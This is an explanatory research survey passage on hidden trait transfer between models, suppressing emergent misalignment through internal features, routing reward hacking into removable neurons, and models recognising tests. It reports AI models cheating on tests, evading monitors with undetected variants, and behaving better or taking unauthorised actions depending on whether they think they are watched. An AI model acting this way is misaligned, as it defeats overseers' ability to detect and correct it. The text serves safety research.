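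*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work which found that transfer depends on a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removed the effect, but finding them requires knowing which traits to compare. Tang and colleagues also found that much of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies, the random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

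Some apparent cases of hidden transfer are easier to deal with. A variant called phantom transfer works between unrelated models. It uses ordinary written answers from which researchers have removed every reference to the preferred subject. Feng and colleagues report that later studies found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading. A better filter might remove such traces, but it can't remove a signal that has no meaning to a reader.

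Selecting existing data, without generating new text, can also transmit a trait. In logit-linear selection, a model given a biasing instruction scores pairs of answers from a dataset, and the researchers keep the pairs where the instruction most shifts the model towards the preferred answer. A student trained on those pairs acquires the bias. The researchers chose the pairs deliberately, but the result suggests that a language model used to filter data could pass on some of its own dispositions through the examples it keeps.

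The most useful safeguard may therefore be to check where the data came from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends tracking which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. A developer could also generate data with a model from a different family. This would reduce the risk, though not remove it, because transfer is much weaker between models that started differently.

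## Suppressing unwanted dispositions through internal features

If a filter can't find the examples that give a model a bad disposition, a developer can look at what training changes inside the model. Some internal features may carry the disposition, and the developer can stop training from strengthening them. The developer can also make training store the disposition in weights that can later be deleted. Either method may remove the disposition, or may only block one of the ways it affects the output.

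### Features that induce and repair misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when harmful training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. It is a convenient test case because researchers can compare the same model before and after the training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) made this comparison in *BLOCK-EM* with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they fine-tuned on wrong financial advice.

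They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 of 32 into about 131,000 features. They then narrowed these down in three stages, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers:

1. **Compare.** They measured how much each feature's average activation differed between the two models, and kept the 250 largest increases and the 250 largest decreases.
2. **Steer.** Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations strengthens or weakens that feature. They pushed each feature in the original model the way fine-tuning had moved it, to see whether the model became misaligned. They also pushed it the opposite way in the misaligned model, to see whether the model recovered. At most 80 features went on to the next stage.
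3. **Calibrate.** For each feature, they found the strongest push that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Among the features that could both induce and repair misalignment, they chose the 20 that repaired it best.

The steering tests matter because a feature can change during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu skipped these tests and blocked the 20 features that had changed most, misalignment fell only partly. Blocking 20 random features didn't reduce it at all.

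The tests also show that strengthening a feature the original model already had was enough to produce misalignment, so harmful training doesn't have to create it from nothing.

### A one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty added to the usual loss. For a feature that had risen with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

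where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength. For a feature that had fallen, z and z₀ swap places. If z₀ is 2, for example, training can lower the activation to 1 at no cost, but raising it to 3 costs λ and raising it to 4 costs 4λ. All other features can change freely.

The model was still supposed to learn the bad advice in its training data, but without behaving badly elsewhere. No real developer would want a model to learn that advice, but this requirement makes the test harder because the behaviour to keep closely resembles the behaviour to prevent.

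After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of 29 prompts were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. A penalty with λ = 1,000 lowered the misalignment rate to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers. With λ = 100,000, the rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a better result, with 3% misalignment and little added incoherence.

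Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced emergent misalignment from other harmful training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu averaged the results over six domains from a collection that included bad legal and career advice and code with security flaws. At λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models gave the bad advice they had been trained to give 4.14% less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that different kinds of harmful data strengthen many of the same features. Penalizing features found with bad health advice likewise reduced misalignment from bad financial advice.

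A set of 42 features worked even better, reducing misalignment by 95% to 98% and improving performance on the training task. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the paper reports it as 25% in one place and 40% in another.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives:

- **Inoculation prompting** asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards.
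- **Preventative steering** pushes the activations towards the unwanted trait during training, so the weights have less need to learn it.
- **Test-time steering** pushes the activations away from the trait when the finished model runs.
- **KL regularisation** penalises any departure from the original model's predictions.

BLOCK-EM gave the best combination of low misalignment and high task performance. For a similar reduction in misalignment, KL regularisation interfered more with learning the task, which makes sense because it penalises every change in the model's predictions, including the wanted ones. The evaluation used only 29 prompts, with language models as judges, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

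### Misalignment returns with longer training

These results come from a single pass through 5,900 training examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again, and monitoring them alone would not have revealed the misalignment.

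Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. One is that further training changed what the features mean, so the penalty no longer acted on the right thing. They think this is unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20 activations accurately. That is weak evidence, since accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning.

Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20, so changes in those layers were not necessary. When the later layers were trained, they may also have learned to produce misalignment by themselves, since the penalty at layer 20 doesn't affect their training.

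They favour the explanation that the earlier layers learned to send a similar signal through features the penalty didn't cover. To test this, they ran the original and newly misaligned models side by side. For each word the misaligned model generated, they replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's. Misaligned answers disappeared completely, none of the answers became incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The later layers were unchanged, so they could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20.

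In a second experiment, they replaced only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. This reduced misalignment more before layer 20 than at layer 20 or later. They consider this weaker evidence because the model then generated its answer without further intervention.

They also repeated the feature search on the newly misaligned model. The 20 best features at layer 20 had about 60% of the original set's average effect on behaviour. During longer training, blocking a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower than blocking the original 20 did.

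BLOCK-EM therefore suppresses the main mechanism behind misalignment but doesn't remove its cause. Training on the data still rewards bad advice, and a general tendency to behave badly is one way to produce it. The shift resembles what Khani and Liang found in linear models, where removing one spurious feature increased the weight on another. The blocked features also remain in the model at their original strength, and steering along them had made the original model misbehave.

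### Routing cheating into removable neurons

To penalise features, researchers need a misaligned model to identify which features matter. Gradient routing, which SGTM and GRAM use for dangerous knowledge, avoids this because researchers choose in advance which weights will learn the unwanted behaviour. In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring attempts at tasks more likely, so a loophole in the scoring can teach the model to cheat (reward hacking).

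If a developer uses a monitor to catch this cheating and subtracts points from flagged attempts, training favours whatever cheating the monitor misses. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, a model earns 1 point for correctly naming the colour of a banana. A deliberate flaw in the scoring also gives it 0.1 points for each word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, "A banana is indeed yellow" still scores 1.1, compared with 1 for the plain answer, and the trained model consistently used "indeed".

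Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward for each attempt alone and uses the monitor only to choose which weights to train. They freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons to every block, called retain and forget:

| Training attempt | Retain neurons | Forget neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | No update | Double update |
| Not flagged | Normal update | Normal update |
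| Anchor task, with the forget neurons off | Normal update | No update |

After training, the developer deletes the forget neurons. The double update keeps the total strength of training about the same for flagged and unflagged attempts. Otherwise, training would reinforce flagged cheating less than other cheating, and the monitor would again act as a penalty. The anchor tasks, which ideally have no loophole, train the model in the form people will use.

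In the main experiment, Qwen3 8B solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a short program and a test for it. The scoring accepted any program that passed the model's own test, so the model could cheat by weakening the test or changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only tests that always pass. The model cheated in 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning, because Ward and colleagues had fine-tuned it on data that included some cheating.

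| Method | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Both groups of neurons, without routing | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model learned to remove another check from the test. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that this model didn't cheat. GRAFT also preserved what the model had learned about the task. On a version of the puzzles without the loophole, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

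Models trained with inoculation prompting or preventative steering cheated more and solved fewer puzzles than models trained with GRAFT. But when only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT, so the ranking depends on the training environment.

Deleting the forget neurons also reduced a kind of cheating that had not been possible in the puzzles. On a different set of programming problems, the model cheated in 39.6% of attempts with the neurons in place, mostly by writing the expected answers into its program, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning. Deleting the neurons lowered the rate to 9.9%. In four of five further versions with less familiar prompts, however, deleting them hardly changed the rate.

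The main experiment only weakly tests what happens to cheating that the monitor misses, because such cheating never became common during GRAFT's training. The model already earned full reward from tests that always pass, so it had little to gain from cheating in other ways.

### When the monitor misses cases

Ward and colleagues tested this more directly with a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. In some of them, the model kept cheating in undetectable ways throughout training. Even so, deleting the forget neurons left less cheating than any other method they tried. Models trained by penalising or discarding flagged attempts still cheated, almost entirely in undetectable ways. But GRAFT often did worse than the penalty on the task itself, perhaps because some useful learning had gone into the forget neurons.

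They then made the monitor randomly miss some of the cheating it could detect. GRAFT led to less cheating than the penalty at every detection rate, even when the monitor flagged only 10% of those cases. At that rate, GRAFT still reduced cheating substantially in many of the environments.

It is worse for a monitor to miss the most common kind of cheating than to miss cases at random. In one environment, the model earned extra points for adding unnecessary words to sums. It already tended to use "indeed", which the monitor detected, and rarely used the three words the monitor missed. When Ward and colleagues reversed which words the monitor could detect, the model cheated about 60% of the time even after deletion. The reversal made little difference in two other environments, where the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the cheating.

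A larger experiment used supervised fine-tuning on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of those, which left cheating in about 44% of the unlabelled records. They trained Qwen3 32B on all the records, then tested it on 99 new tasks, prompting it to look for shortcuts. With GRAFT, it never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks, and a model with both groups of neurons but no routing cheated on about 80%.

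Without that prompt, nearly every method held cheating below about 5%, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method. They also point out that developers may not want a model to ignore an instruction to look for shortcuts.

This experiment combines removal with suppression. Deleting the forget neurons removes whatever they learned about cheating. But the untrained model's weights, which produced cheating on 30% of tasks, stay frozen, so the retain neurons must be overriding that tendency. Deleting them too would restore the untrained model exactly. Ward and colleagues don't report how much fine-tuning would bring back cheating with the retain neurons in place.

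It is also unclear why the retain neurons learn so little from unflagged cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget neurons already make cheating likely, which leaves less for other weights to learn, as in inoculation prompting. The forget neurons may also absorb most of each update because they already contain relevant features. The evidence for absorption is weak, because update sizes differed less between the two groups of neurons than earlier work on SGTM had reported.

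GRAFT can't help if the model never produces an honest attempt. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, even where cheating earned no reward, so training had no correct answers to reinforce.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The results above depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A developer can use suppression to diagnose this, rather than to repair it, by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse.

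Anthropic used this check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how features related to evaluations became more active during post-training. Steering against them made the model less likely to say it was being tested and sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* gives the increase as 0% to 8%.

Anthropic repeated the check with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card's results, suppressing the relevant directions made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* also reports the increase in cooperation with misuse.

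If suppressing features that represent the test makes a model behave worse, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. In that case, training taught the model when to hide the bad disposition, or at least when not to act on it, without removing it. But steering can also disturb unrelated processing, so developers need to compare the result with the effect of equally strong steering in other directions. A lack of change is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent the test in features that the developer didn't suppress. Misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM, which shows how incomplete the set of suppressed features can be.

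Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into words to read Claude Mythos 5.1's internal states in transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most came from an early version of the model. In some, the model internally treated the situation as a test, never mentioned this, and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. These readings show that the model can recognise tests, but that part of the system card reports no experiment suppressing this recognition, so it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

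In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the next version's system card on this point. The post notes that recognizing a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

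A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and changing the prompt doesn't show which internal features were responsible. Still, Fable 5.2 kept a tendency to cheat that a test announced this way would have largely missed.
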